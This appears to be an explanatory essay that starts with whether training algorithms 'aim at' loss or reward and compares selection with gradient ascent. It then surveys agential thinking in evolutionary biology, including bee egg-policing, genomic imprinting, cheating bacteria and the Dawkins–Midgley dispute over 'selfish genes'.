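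Strictly speaking, the planner aims at *predicted* reward. If its reward model wrongly gives a worthless answer 100, best-of-n will return that answer, and a larger n makes such an error more likely to appear among the samples.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which popularized debate about this contrast, covers only policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model. The contrast is about the training algorithm, so it leaves open whether simple policy-gradient training can produce a network that internally plans to get reward.

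### Selection as a kind of gradient ascent

People often compare training to evolution, and there is an exact mathematical link. Let xᵢ be type i's share of a population, fᵢ its fitness, measured as a growth rate, and f̄ the average fitness. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

so types with above-average fitness become more common. For bacteria with growth rates of 1.1 and 1.0, the carriers' share p grows at the rate 0.1p(1 − p). Mean fitness is 1 + 0.1p, which has a slope of 0.1 everywhere. Ordinary gradient ascent would therefore raise p at a steady rate, whereas selection multiplies the slope by p(1 − p), so the variant spreads slowly while it is rare. Mathematicians still count this as gradient ascent, with an unusual measure of distance, the Shahshahani metric, in which a small change in the share of a rare type counts as a large one.

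Selection increases mean fitness in this way only if each type's fitness is constant or the types affect one another symmetrically, as versions of a gene do in the sickle-cell model. The cooperators and defectors meet neither condition, because cooperators help defectors and get nothing back. Selection there increases the share of defectors instead. In the side-blotched lizards, where three types of male replace one another in a cycle, there may be no quantity that selection always increases, because a quantity that always increases cannot return to its starting value.

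The replicator equation also describes a form of reinforcement learning. If xᵢ is the probability of an action and fᵢ is its reward, and the model has a separate parameter for every action, the equation gives the average course of the "natural" policy gradient. This variant of the policy gradient adjusts each step for how strongly it changes the probabilities. In both settings a share of zero stays at zero, so selection cannot spread a mutation that no organism carries, and training cannot reinforce an action that the model never takes.

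Biologists have an equation for traits such as body size that looks even more like gradient descent. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande showed in the 1970s that, under certain assumptions, the average traits of a population change in one generation by

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, W̄ is mean fitness, and G describes how much heritable variation the population has in each trait and how the traits vary together. G takes the place of the learning rate, but nobody sets it. A population with no heritable variation in some direction doesn't move that way, however steep the slope. The equation assumes that traits follow a bell curve and that a trait's success doesn't depend on how common it is.

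These equations describe changes in averages and proportions, but the mechanisms behind them have little in common. Gradient descent has no population and no reproduction, so a model that it is said to have "selected" had no rivals. (Engineers do sometimes train several models and keep the best, which is selection in a more literal sense.) Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and an organism's reproductive success is a single result for its whole genome. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, gives a separate slope for every parameter at every step, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions of parameters. Gradient descent can therefore move all of them in a useful direction without first testing a model with the new values. This makes it much more efficient than selection, though neither process anticipates later steps.

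### Whose aim it is

When "aims at low loss" means that the engineers want low loss, it is true even of a training run that diverges, just as an archer who misses was still aiming at the target.

"Gradient descent aims at low loss" is accurate shorthand for the claim that, with a suitable step size, the loss usually falls over many steps. The phrase misleads when someone uses it to predict that the loss will fall at every step, that training will find the lowest possible loss, or that it will produce one particular model out of the many that fit the data. Similarly, "reinforcement learning maximizes reward" correctly names the quantity that the mathematics is about, but it is a poor guide to what happens to a rewarding action that the model rarely takes. By contrast, "aims at predicted reward" literally describes a program that ranks options by predicted reward.

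Even the engineers may not want the lowest training loss they can get. Smith and colleagues point out that the step size that gives the best accuracy on new data is often larger than the one that gives the lowest training loss. An engineer who knows this and wants a model that works on new data will choose the larger step and accept a higher training loss.

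## Treating organisms and genes as if they were agents

Unlike an engineer choosing a step size, a worker honeybee that eats another worker's egg probably has no reasons for what she does. Yet biologists explain and even predict her behavior by supposing that she wants the colony to rear the queen's sons rather than other workers' sons. Okasha calls this type 1 thinking because the supposed agent, the bee, is a product of selection.

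### From an interest to a prediction

A biologist who treats an organism as an agent assigns it an interest, works out which behaviour would best serve that interest, and predicts that the organism will behave that way. The interest is usually inclusive fitness, so the prediction depends on relatedness.

Male honeybees develop from unfertilized eggs, so a worker can have sons without mating. By the usual measure, a worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8 if the two workers share a father and 1/8 if they don't. If the queen mated with n males, and each fathered an equal share of the workers, the average relatedness to another worker's son is about

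1/8 + 1/(4n).

A worker bee's average relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8 if their queen mated with one male, 1/4 if she mated with two and 0.15 if she mated with ten. The worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4 in every case. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so if a worker were trying to spread her genes, she should destroy other workers' eggs and leave the queen's alone. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher gave colonies eggs laid by queens and by workers, and the workers removed the worker-laid ones much faster. Relatedness can't be the whole explanation, because workers also eat one another's eggs in some species whose queens mate only once.

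Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple, and her behaviour too rigid, for her to want anything. Saying that she "wants" something refers to why the behaviour evolved, not to what triggers it in a particular bee. People easily confuse the two. *Portia* spiders, for example, make long detours to reach their prey and appear to survey the ground before they start. Experiments showed that the spider picks its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines, and plans nothing. Someone who treated the spider as an agent would be right that the detour serves to catch prey, but wrong to infer that the spider had worked out a route.

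According to Wilson, Okasha's book gives three kinds of biological fact that can justify treating something as an agent: its behaviour is goal-directed, it responds flexibly to its surroundings, or it has adaptations (traits that evolved because they raised fitness). Many animals qualify on all three grounds, whereas genes qualify only on the third.

### Unity of purpose

A single trait can have a function regardless of the organism's other traits, but an agent's goal has to explain many traits together. Okasha therefore requires unity of purpose, meaning that the traits evolved because they serve one overall goal, normally the organism's own fitness. He compares this to how we understand people. We can tolerate some inconsistency, but if someone's aims and actions conflict too much, we can no longer say what they are trying to do.

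In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome whose genes kill the sperm that carry a Y. These males have far fewer working sperm, but every surviving sperm carries that X, instead of about half. A biologist who asked what the fly gains from this would find no answer. Similarly, an ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so the climb makes sense only as serving the fluke.

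Wilson points out that, read strictly, the condition would exclude nearly every organism, because some conflict among genes is widespread. Okasha asks only that organisms come close to meeting it, and he thinks they usually do because they have evolved ways of suppressing such conflict. One is fair meiosis, the cell division that gives each of an animal's two copies of a gene an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg. A gene that cannot improve those odds spreads mainly by helping the whole body reproduce. Nearly all the other genes are in the same position, so their effects tend to serve the same end.

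### Sterile plants and silent genes

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a few genes of their own. In most flowering plants, these genes pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen. Some of these genes stop the plant from making working pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility.

Suppose an ordinary plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fertilizes 100 seeds on other plants. A male-sterile plant saves the resources that would have gone into pollen and makes 110 seeds. A gene in the nucleus has an even chance of entering each seed that the plant mothers or fathers, so sterility cuts its expected number of copies from 100 to 55. Sterility raises the number for a mitochondrial gene from 100 to 110.

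Male sterility in plants makes sense if biologists treat it as a goal of a mitochondrial gene, which benefits from extra seeds but not from pollen, rather than as a goal of the plant. This predicts where sterility genes should be. In the mitochondria, they can spread if they increase the plant's seeds at all, whereas in the nucleus they would have to more than double them, as the geneticist Dan Lewis worked out in 1941. It also predicts that nuclear genes that restore pollen should spread in response. Plant geneticists have found both mitochondrial sterility genes and nuclear restorer genes in many species, and breeders use them together to produce hybrid seed.

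David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, explains genomic imprinting by distinguishing the gene copies an organism inherits from its mother from those it inherits from its father. Mammals use both copies of most genes. For a small number of imprinted genes, one copy is silent, and which one depends on the parent it came from. Haig attributes this to the two copies' different chances of appearing in the mother's later offspring.

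Suppose a fetus can take extra food from its mother, with a benefit of 1 to itself and a total cost of 3 to her later offspring, both measured in expected survivors. The gene copy that the fetus inherited from its mother has a 1/2 chance of being in each of those offspring. If that copy were an agent trying to spread itself, it would count the cost as 1.5 and leave the food, because the cost exceeds the benefit. The copy from the father can be in a later offspring only if he fathers that one too. If the chance of that is 0.2, the paternal copy has a 0.1 chance of being in each later offspring, so it would count the cost as 0.3 and take the food.

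Genes that promote a fetus's growth should therefore tend to be active when they come from the father, and genes that restrain it when they come from the mother. Haig and Mark Westoby published the argument in 1989, two years before geneticists identified the first imprinted genes in mice. One of these genes makes a growth factor, IGF2. Pups that inherit a broken copy from their father are born at about 60% of normal weight, while those that inherit it from their mother grow normally. Another gene, whose product removes IGF2, is active only when it comes from the mother. If the same male fathered all of a female's young, her other young would be equally likely to carry either copy, so there should be less conflict in monogamous species. Crosses between two species of American mouse fit this prediction. When the father belongs to the promiscuous species and the mother to the monogamous one,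 the fetuses grow too large, and in the reverse cross they are small. Some imprinted genes fit the theory less well, and biologists have proposed other theories.

Imprinting also raises the question of what "gene" refers to when we say a gene has interests. Gardner argues that Haig's contrast makes sense only for physical pieces of DNA, because the same version of a gene comes from the mother in some bodies and from the father in others. That restriction seems too strong, because one could instead credit the version with a conditional strategy, to promote growth when it comes from a father and not otherwise, and the arithmetic would be the same.

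### Whether the move to genes is forced

Wilson doubts that cases like these require us to treat genes as agents. In his example, some red fire ant workers decapitate queens that have two copies of one version of a gene called Gp-9. The killers have a different genotype from the queens and probably recognize them by smell. In terms of the gene, the killing removes copies of a rival version. But whole ants smell and kill the queens, so Wilson sees no reason not to treat the worker as the agent. He thinks biologists should move to another level only when necessary, not whenever possible. One could likewise treat a male-sterile plant as an agent that "tolerates" its mitochondria, since human agents put up with plenty of inner conflict. Wilson also suspects that genes pass Okasha's test too easily, because their only purpose to begin with is to outcompete the alternative versions.

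He is right that biologists rarely need to treat anything as an agent. They could count copies instead, as in the seed arithmetic. But "the plant tolerates sterility" would fit a sterility gene in the nucleus just as well as one in the mitochondria, so it doesn't predict where the gene is. Similarly, an ant with an interest in rearing as many relatives as possible has no obvious reason to sort queens by this one gene. Treating the gene as the agent is useful in these cases because someone who started from its interest could have predicted the trait.

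### A trap or a good trick

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls the agential view of evolution "something of a trap". He grants that it helps biologists find hypotheses, but worries that people who begin to explain things by agendas find it hard to stop and become reluctant to accept explanations without them. He calls the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome "Darwinian paranoia", a term he takes from the writer Richard Francis.

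Godfrey-Smith's more specific objection is that picturing evolution as the pursuit of long-term goals leads people to think it needs enduring things such as genes. An agent that pursues a goal over many generations must last long enough to achieve it or fail, and organisms die while genes persist as copies. He thinks evolution needs only new individuals that resemble their parents to some degree. The usual disclaimer that genes don't literally want anything doesn't correct this mistake, which is about what selection requires.

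Daniel Dennett, the best-known philosophical defender of such language, reviewed the book in 2011. He held that we take the "intentional stance" towards a thing when we work out what it ought to believe and desire, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He saw no sharp line between things that really have beliefs and things we usefully treat as if they did. Veit quotes him as saying that he had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" from Godfrey-Smith but found none.

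Agential thinking can go badly wrong when it picks the wrong agent. Wynne-Edwards, for example, proposed that birds limit their breeding for the good of the group. His critics corrected the mistake by asking what would serve the individual bird. Because that is agential thinking too, the episode doesn't discredit the method.

Gardner defends the method because it makes problems easier to solve. He accepts that the goals are fictions, since successful models are full of them. Ecologists who study cycles in rabbit numbers, for example, often treat the size of the population as a complex number, even though an actual population size has no imaginary part. The evolutionary biologist Arvid Ågren, in *Looking at genes through a human lens*, also defends the practice, provided that biologists are rigorous about it. He suggests that it is most useful for things totally unlike us, perhaps because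 nobody is then tempted to take it literally.

Veit is not persuaded. Biologists' constant use of agential language is weak evidence that it helps them if people also find it hard to resist. He argues that where it does work, biologists have already identified the right unit of selection and the right pressures, and that it is unclear what talk of agents adds beyond a neat summary. The history of imprinting counts against this last point, since Haig and Westoby reasoned from the interests of genes that nobody had yet found in mice.

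### Bacteria that save the mat

To meet Dennett's demand, Veit offers an example from the laboratory of the biologist Paul Rainey. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally lives as single cells in a broth. Mutants soon appear that make a glue, which keeps their daughter cells attached. Making glue slows their growth, but the attached cells form a mat across the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. Further mutants, which biologists call cheats, then stop making glue. They still get the oxygen, multiply faster than their neighbours, and eventually cause the mat to collapse.

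In 2010 Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats might also be how the mat reproduces. Glued cells are stuck in a doomed mat, but cheats can leave, and their descendants can mutate back into glue-makers and start another mat. Cheats would then resemble an animal's eggs and sperm, which don't help run the body from day to day but produce the next generation.

Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2014. By Veit's account, they started with 140 beakers. They selected for lines of bacteria whose mats persisted, and compared two life cycles. In one, each new mat had to come from the cheats of an old one. In the other, the researchers founded new mats from glue-makers and purged the cheats. The mats that reproduced through cheats ended up fitter, as mats, than those in the purged lines. In the lines that reproduced through cheats, but not in the purged lines, selection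 also favoured a more reliable switch between the two forms, and the mats' success no longer tracked that of their individual cells.

The theoretical biologist Corina Tarnita concluded in 2017 that microbiologists should speak of "producers" and "non-producers", which leave more hypotheses open than "cooperators" and "cheats" do. Her second case was the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose starving cells gather into a body that releases spores. One strain could make spores only by joining others, and it brought down their cooperation in the laboratory. It then mutated into a new type that could make spores by itself and outcompeted the rest. Veit claims only that a word like "cheat" makes it harder to think of a helpful role for such cells. He leaves open whether the mistake was to call these cells cheats or to think of them as agents at all.

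The agent model correctly predicts that if each cell's interest is to leave more descendants in the mat, non-producers will spread and the mat will fail. But it leaves out how one mat gives rise to the next. A biologist who assigned an interest to a line of mats would ask how a mat could leave offspring, and would soon look for cells that can detach. This is still agential thinking, but the agent is the line of mats and the period is longer. Using different words would not have fixed the omission, because a model with two fixed types and no mutation between them cannot represent a life cycle.

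The word may still have done harm. "Cheat" implies that the mat would be better off without such cells, which is true within one mat's lifetime but was false over many lifetimes in the cheat-based regime. But Veit gives no evidence that anyone thought of the hypothesis and dropped it because of the word, and "Cheats as first propagules" proposed the hypothesis with the word in its title. The experiment is a good reason to state the period over which a trait helps or harms, but it is a rather weak answer to Dennett.

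### Agency as a real property of organisms

Some biologists and philosophers think the agency of organisms is more than a useful fiction. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* recounts the philosopher Denis Walsh's complaint that evolutionary theory focuses on populations and genes and leaves little place for the organism. Walsh argues that organisms take part in evolution as agents. The term has no settled meaning in this debate, and Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) says that to some extent it can mean whatever one wants.

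In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne dispute the claim that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. They argue that a goal explains nothing unless we can identify it independently of what the organism ends up doing. If a stem cell dies instead of becoming a muscle cell, for example, its death doesn't show whether dying was its goal. They think that for organisms without minds, we can determine this only from the history of selection. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. This looks self-destructive, and only counting their offspring can show whether it is adaptive. Appealing to agency doesn't help explain mechanisms either. Saying that "the body pursues the goal of healing" doesn't help predict when a wound will fail to heal, whereas studying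 the signals between cells does.

DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the argument that because human agency evolved gradually, bacteria must have a little of it. Flight evolved gradually too, but it would be silly to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little. These objections don't undermine the honeybee prediction, which requires only that biologists treat the worker *as if* she had an interest. DiFrisco and Gawne object to metaphorical talk of agents mainly when people don't mark it as a metaphor.

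In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to explanation by mechanisms or selection. As he understands it, agency is a phenomenon to explain, like photosynthesis. Selection gave animals their eyes, but nobody thinks that selection alone explains how vision works. Likewise, we can't tell which way a hare will turn, or when a hungry fox will give up, just from knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares. Ball hopes for a general theory of how organisms set goals, rank them and resolve conflicts between them.

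The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both hold that organisms' goal-directedness evolved and works through ordinary mechanisms, and Ball concedes that some advocates of agency have claimed otherwise. They still dispute whether agency is a single phenomenon that one theory could describe. Ball hopes for such a theory but does not yet have one, and he names no mechanism that all agents share in the way that plants share much of the chemistry of photosynthesis. Bourrat and Barron (2026) argue more modestly, in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, that explanations citing goals can be shorter and take less computation than a full account of the steps, and can suggest how something might work, at the risk of leaving something out.

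Godfrey-Smith could have used one of Ball's own examples to support his argument. Ball compares the fox to a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and describes the phage as pursuing its bacterium through simple feedback between sensing and movement. That would fairly describe a white blood cell, but a phage cannot propel itself and drifts until it bumps into a cell it can infect.

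## The dispute over calling genes selfish

The best-known description of genes as agents is the title of *The Selfish Gene*, published in 1976 by Richard Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford. He argued that adaptations exist because they helped genes survive, rather than because they helped species, groups or, strictly speaking, individual animals. Most of the theory came from other biologists, above all W. D. Hamilton, George Williams, Robert Trivers and John Maynard Smith. People have argued about the title ever since, often without noticing they were arguing about different things.

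### What Dawkins meant by the two words

Dawkins defined "selfish" by effects on survival, not by motives. An entity is altruistic if it raises another such entity's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite. Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, gives the example of an oak tree that is altruistic by this definition because it grows fewer leaves than would be best for it and so casts less shade on nearby saplings.

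A gene survives as copies, which compete with its alleles, the alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. A selfish gene is therefore one whose effects make its copies more common at the expense of its alleles.

"Gene" also has a special sense, which Dawkins took from Williams. It means any stretch of chromosome that could last enough generations for natural selection to act on it. This definition leaves a gene's boundaries vague, and Dawkins (2017), in *The Selfish Gene Revisited*, recalls joking that a strict title for *The Selfish Gene* would have mentioned a slightly selfish big bit of chromosome and an even more selfish little bit.

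On these definitions, any gene that has survived competition is almost bound to be selfish, because a gene that gave way to its alleles would have disappeared. Calling such genes selfish is therefore close to a tautology. The informative part of the theory is about what they make animals do.

### A selfish gene in an altruistic animal

Hamilton showed in the 1960s how a gene could spread by making its carrier help relatives. According to his rule, a gene for helping tends to spread when

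rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relatives and r is their relatedness to the helper. For a rare gene, r is roughly the chance that a relative has inherited a copy from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose a ground squirrel carries a rare gene that makes it call out when it sees a hawk. The call lowers the squirrel's own chance of surviving by 0.1 and raises the chance of each of three full siblings nearby by 0.1. Then c = 0.1, b = 0.3 and rb = 0.15, so the gene should spread. Over 1,000 such calls, 100 callers die who would otherwise have lived, all of them carriers. But the calls save 300 siblings, about 150 of them carriers, which leaves about 50 more carriers than if nobody had called. The other 150 siblings carry rival alleles, but so does nearly everyone else in the population, so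 the gene's share still rises.

If the neighbours were half-siblings, only about 75 of the 300 would carry the gene, and calling would make it rarer. The Freethinker repeats a remark attributed to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which rb equals c.

By Dawkins's definitions, the squirrel is altruistic and its gene is selfish. The calculation doesn't show what the squirrel feels when it calls. It could feel fear, concern for its siblings or nothing.

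### Mackie's grudgers

The exchange in the journal *Philosophy* began when the philosopher J. L. Mackie recommended Dawkins's book to moral philosophers in "The Law of the Jungle" (1978). He emphasized a model in which birds need one another's help to remove parasites. "Suckers" groom any bird, "cheats" accept grooming but never return it, and "grudgers" groom any bird that has not already refused them.

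Suppose that being groomed is worth 3 points, grooming costs 1, and each pair of birds has five chances to groom each other. Two grudgers gain 10 points each. A grudger that meets a cheat loses 1 point and then stops, while the cheat gains 3. If g is the share of grudgers and the rest are cheats, the average gains per partner are

grudgers: 10g − (1 − g) = 11g − 1
cheats: 3g.

Grudgers and cheats do equally well when the share of grudgers, g, is 1/8. Grudgers spread when g is higher, and cheats spread when it is lower. Adding suckers helps the cheats, who can exploit them indefinitely.

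Mackie commented that a grudger is "rather like you and me", and he reproached Socrates and Christ for telling people to return good for evil, which is what suckers do. He also had an idea about biology that Dawkins thought potentially important. Each group would end up almost entirely grudgers or almost entirely cheats, so groups would stay different, and selection among groups might then act on those differences.

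### Midgley's charges and the replies

The moral philosopher Mary Midgley answered Mackie in *Gene-juggling* (1979) by attacking Dawkins. Her first sentence begins, "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". She took Dawkins's central claim to be that human emotional nature is exclusively self-interested. In her view, animals' emotions plainly are not, so he had invented selfish emotions for genes to support the claim.

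Dawkins replied that he had made no such claim and had defined "selfish" without reference to emotions. He argued that philosophers, of all people, should know that a technical term can differ from the everyday word, as when physicists say that particles have "charm" and nobody objects. He also said that even if genes did have selfish feelings, it would not follow that people had them. He disapproved of egoism and doubted that human nature was fundamentally selfish.

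Midgley also cited animal behavior. Parents care for young who will never repay them. Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees that had just been attacked follow the attacker and beg for a reassuring touch, which an animal that bears grudges would be unlikely to do. Midgley thought animals could not calculate future returns, so theories of bargaining could not explain their friendliness.

Dawkins agreed about parents, and pointed out that his book says much more about care among kin than about bargaining. But he denied that reciprocity requires calculation. Large fish let small cleaner fish pick parasites from inside their mouths, and don't eat them afterwards. Trivers's explanation was that each cleaner stays in one place, so a large fish that spares it can come back. Neither fish has to work this out or even remember a favour. Midgley's evidence about what moves animals to act does not contradict Dawkins's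 theory, which was about which ways of acting persist.

Mary Midgley's best argument was about metaphor. She held that a scientific model is a metaphor with its misleading implications removed. Biologists who write about a "mechanism", for example, no longer imply that someone invented it. For "selfish gene", the implication to remove is conscious motive. But she thought Dawkins needed that implication to get from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish", and that when challenged he said he was speaking metaphorically, then carried on as before.

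Mackie replied with "Genes and Egoism" in October 1981, in the same issue as Dawkins, and died that December. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley accepted that Mackie had drawn only modest conclusions and had avoided psychological egoism, the view that people act only from self-interest. She apologized for losing her temper, but kept her basic objections and stated them better.

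This time she accepted that biologists used "selfish" in the sense Dawkins described, but argued that it was a bad technical term. She said a technical sense should normally be a restricted part of a word's ordinary meaning, but "selfish" is ordinarily about motive, which the technical sense removes altogether. Physicists can safely call a property of quarks "charm" because no sentence about quarks makes sense with the word's ordinary meaning, whereas many sentences that use "selfish" in the technical sense read as familiar remarks about human nature. She asked why biologists had not chosen "self-replicating" or "competitive". A writer who had to use "selfish" could at least define it first, avoid phrases like "ruthless selfishness", and leave it out of the title. Dawkins used that phrase on page 2 and did not define "selfish" until page 4.

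Dawkins was right that his book explicitly excluded motives from its definition of "selfish", and Midgley argued in 1979 as if that definition weren't there. The definition doesn't settle whether the book's wording invited conclusions about human nature, and Midgley had the better case on that question.

### "Because we are born selfish"

In the first chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins compares genes to successful Chicago gangsters. He argues that we can expect genes that have survived long competition to be ruthlessly selfish, just as we can guess that a man who has prospered among gangsters is tough. Midgley objected that the comparison told people they were gangsters. Dawkins answered, correctly, that it was about genes and that he could as easily have used a man who had risen in the Church of England as his example.

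But the same chapter contains the sentence "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish." Midgley quoted it in both her articles. In his 1981 reply, Dawkins defended the gangster analogy at length but never mentioned this sentence.

The sentence is hard to defend on any reading. If it means that people naturally care only for themselves, Dawkins said in 1981 that he doubted this. If "selfish" has his technical sense, the sentence means that people naturally raise their own chances of survival at the expense of others, and his own account of parents and siblings implies many exceptions. If it means only that we are born with selfish genes, it is true in his sense but gives no reason to think that people are selfish or that generosity needs teaching, since a selfish gene may make its carrier generous, as it did the squirrel.

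Dawkins makes a similar slip near the end of the book, where he suggests cultivating "pure, disinterested altruism" and adds that it has no place in nature and has never existed before. Midgley pointed out in 1983 that he could not mean altruism as he had defined it, because the book describes many animals that show it. He must have meant altruism of motive, which he had said the book was not about.

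Dawkins eventually withdrew the sentence. In his introduction to the 30th-anniversary edition (2006), quoted in Scientific American's *Selfish Genes Also Must Cooperate*, he conceded that "born selfish" is misleading and asked readers to "mentally delete that rogue sentence and others like it". The article criticizes him for not specifying the others. He did say that the lapses were mainly in the first chapter. He also explained that he had not thought clearly about the difference between genes and the organisms that carry them until 1978, so by that account he could have made the concession in 1981.

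Withdrawing the sentence leaves the theory intact, because neither Hamilton's rule nor the definitions depend on it. That is a good reason to think the sentence came from the word "selfish" rather than from the theory.

### Whether the word is apt

Critics of the word "selfish" can accept everything Dawkins says about evolution. Philip Ball, reviewing the legacy of *The Selfish Gene* for *Scientific American* in 2026, discussed Dawkins's remark that genes are also "co-operative". *For Dawkins, a Second Sour Publishing Anniversary* (2026), a hostile article on the pro-intelligent-design site Science and Culture Today, quotes Ball asking what the metaphor explains if a word works as well as its antonym. Chemistry World's *Why Richard Dawkins' The selfish gene is only part of the story* likewise takes Dawkins's admission that he could have called the book *The Cooperative Gene* as proof that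 his choice was not neutral.

Dawkins has a fairly good answer. A gene competes with its alleles, but it shares bodies with thousands of genes at other places on the chromosomes. It is more likely to spread if it works well with the genes it usually occurs with, so selection favours genes that cooperate in building bodies. He insists that selection still favours each gene separately, against the background of the others, rather than the whole set as a unit. A gene can therefore be called selfish towards its alleles and cooperative with genes at other places on the chromosomes.

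However, that answer makes every lasting gene selfish, so the word does not distinguish a gene for haemoglobin from the X-chromosome genes that kill a fly's Y-bearing sperm. Geneticists often use "selfish" more narrowly, for DNA that spreads without helping the organism or at its expense. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel used it this way in the title of a 1980 paper on "selfish DNA". In this narrower sense, "selfish" describes a specific property that most genes lack.

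In *Not selfish — and not really genes*, the journalist Andrew Brown (2026) identifies a second technical sense of "selfish" in Dawkins, which just means having a distinct identity that selection can act on. He thinks Dawkins would have prevented a lot of confusion by giving that idea a new name. Brown also says Dawkins's title worked because it was shocking, and that nobody would have noticed a book called *The Altruistic Gene*. The shock value explains the choice of word but doesn't make it a good scientific term.

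### Whether genes are the units of selection

Someone could dislike the word "selfish" and still agree that selection acts on genes, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould disagreed with that claim itself. He argued in 1977 that selection cannot "see" genes and must accept or reject whole bodies. Dawkins replied that he couldn't imagine what it would mean for selection to see a gene directly. Genes succeed through their effects on bodies, but bodies die, and only genes last, as copies.

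Gould later compared genes to bookkeeping, a record of what selection has done. In *The Genetic Book of the Dead* (2024), extracted in Vietnamese in Znews' *Vai trò của gene trong tiến hóa*, Dawkins objects that a ledger entry does not cause the next transaction, whereas a gene helps cause its own later success. He is right that genes are causes, since replacing the squirrel's gene with its allele would stop the calls, but it is still the squirrel that the hawk catches, not the gene.

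Both facts fit a distinction Dawkins drew after 1976. *Replicators* are the things that get copied, usually genes, and *vehicles* are the things that carry them and interact with the world, usually organisms. The philosopher David Hull drew a similar distinction but called the second role the "interactor". Brown prefers Hull's word because "vehicle" makes organisms sound passive, although what they do determines which genes get copied. He adds that replication and interaction are roles, and that one thing can fill both, as the earliest self-copying molecules presumably did.

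If genes and organisms have different roles, it is unclear why only one of them should count as the fundamental unit. Midgley asked in 1979 whether the fundamental unit of economics was a coin, a worker or a factory. The squirrel example supports her, because checking whether rb exceeds c for the animal gives the same answer as counting surviving carriers of the gene. Dawkins wrote in 1981 that explaining maternal care by the mother's inclusive fitness was essentially the same as explaining it by genes, though he found the genetic explanation simpler.

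His defenders are usually also asking who benefits. In *Evolution Explains the Human Condition*, a 2026 essay on Trivers in Persuasion, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that an organ or instinct is ultimately for the gene, not for the group or even the individual. The claim fits the calling squirrel, which on average loses by calling. It adds little for eyes, which benefit both the animal and its genes.

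The historian and philosopher of biology Koen Tanghe (2025), in *The Selfish Gene at 50*, thinks Dawkins advanced an important idea for the wrong reason, as a misguided argument against group selection. Dawkins's later distinction supports this criticism. He now says that genes are replicators, while individuals, groups and species are vehicles, so genes are not the lowest level of the same hierarchy. If so, the fact that genes are replicators cannot show that groups are never vehicles. That depends on whether groups differ enough, and reproduce fast enough, to matter. Williams argued that they usually don't, and his arguments do not require calling genes selfish.

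Godfrey-Smith goes further. He thinks lasting replicators seem necessary only to people who picture evolution as the pursuit of long-term goals. Dawkins still encourages this picture. In New Humanist's *Richard Dawkins on our immortal genes*, he calls genes "immortal or semi-immortal" and says they guide the individual to preserve them. Yet selection can raise a population's average height whenever tall parents tend to have tall children and have more children than short parents do, even if nothing passes from parent to child unchanged.

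But lasting genes do help selection produce complicated adaptations. If every child were exactly the average of two randomly paired parents, the variance in height would halve each generation, and after ten generations less than a thousandth would remain. Unless many new differences kept arising, selection would soon have no variation to act on. Genes pass on whole instead of blending, so the differences survive. Godfrey-Smith is right about the minimum that selection requires, but Dawkins's lasting genes help to explain why selection can achieve so much in sexual species.

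### Whether genes determine behaviour

A gene could be the unit of selection even if it had only a small influence on what its carrier does. Suppose the squirrel's gene raises the chance of calling from 50% to 55%. If carriers see 20,000 hawks in total, they will make 1,000 extra calls, and there will again be 50 more surviving carriers. The gene still spreads, though more slowly than one that guaranteed a call.

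Midgley argued in 1979 that selection among genes would require behaviour to come in separate pieces, each governed by one gene, and that geneticists had long known that it does not. Dawkins replied that "a gene for X" always refers to a difference between individuals. If one version of a gene damaged the brain so that its carriers could not learn to read, the normal version would count as a gene for reading, even though reading also requires many other genes, a teacher and a written language. He compared the genome to a cake recipe, in which changing one word can change the whole cake even though no crumb corresponds to a particular word.

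This answers her objection about genetics. It also shows how easily the shorthand misleads, since most people who heard of "a gene for reading" would imagine something quite different.

The physiologist Denis Noble holds that there are no genes for anything, and that organisms use genes rather than being caused by them. Dawkins responds that genes must be active causes or natural selection could not work (*"Gene bất tử"*, Znews, another Vietnamese extract from his 2024 book). The two claims are partly compatible, because a cell uses DNA to make a protein, and a difference in DNA can still cause a difference between two animals.

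Other critics argue that a new environment may first produce a new trait in many individuals, and that selection then favours genes that make the trait more reliable. Gizmodo's *It's time to get skeptical about the selfish gene* quotes the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard on this point: "The gene does not lead. It follows." If they are right, genes are the source of new traits less often than popular accounts suggest, but the second step is still selection among versions of genes.

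Dawkins has always denied that genes make behaviour inevitable. *The Selfish Gene* ends by claiming that people can rebel against their genes, and he later gave contraception as an everyday example. Stewart-Williams, in *Top 12 Richard Dawkins Quotes*, reproduces his argument that genetic causes are no harder to escape than environmental ones, and no better as excuses. That is a good reply to someone who says "my genes made me do it", but only evidence about a particular trait, such as aggression, can show how far it varies with upbringing.

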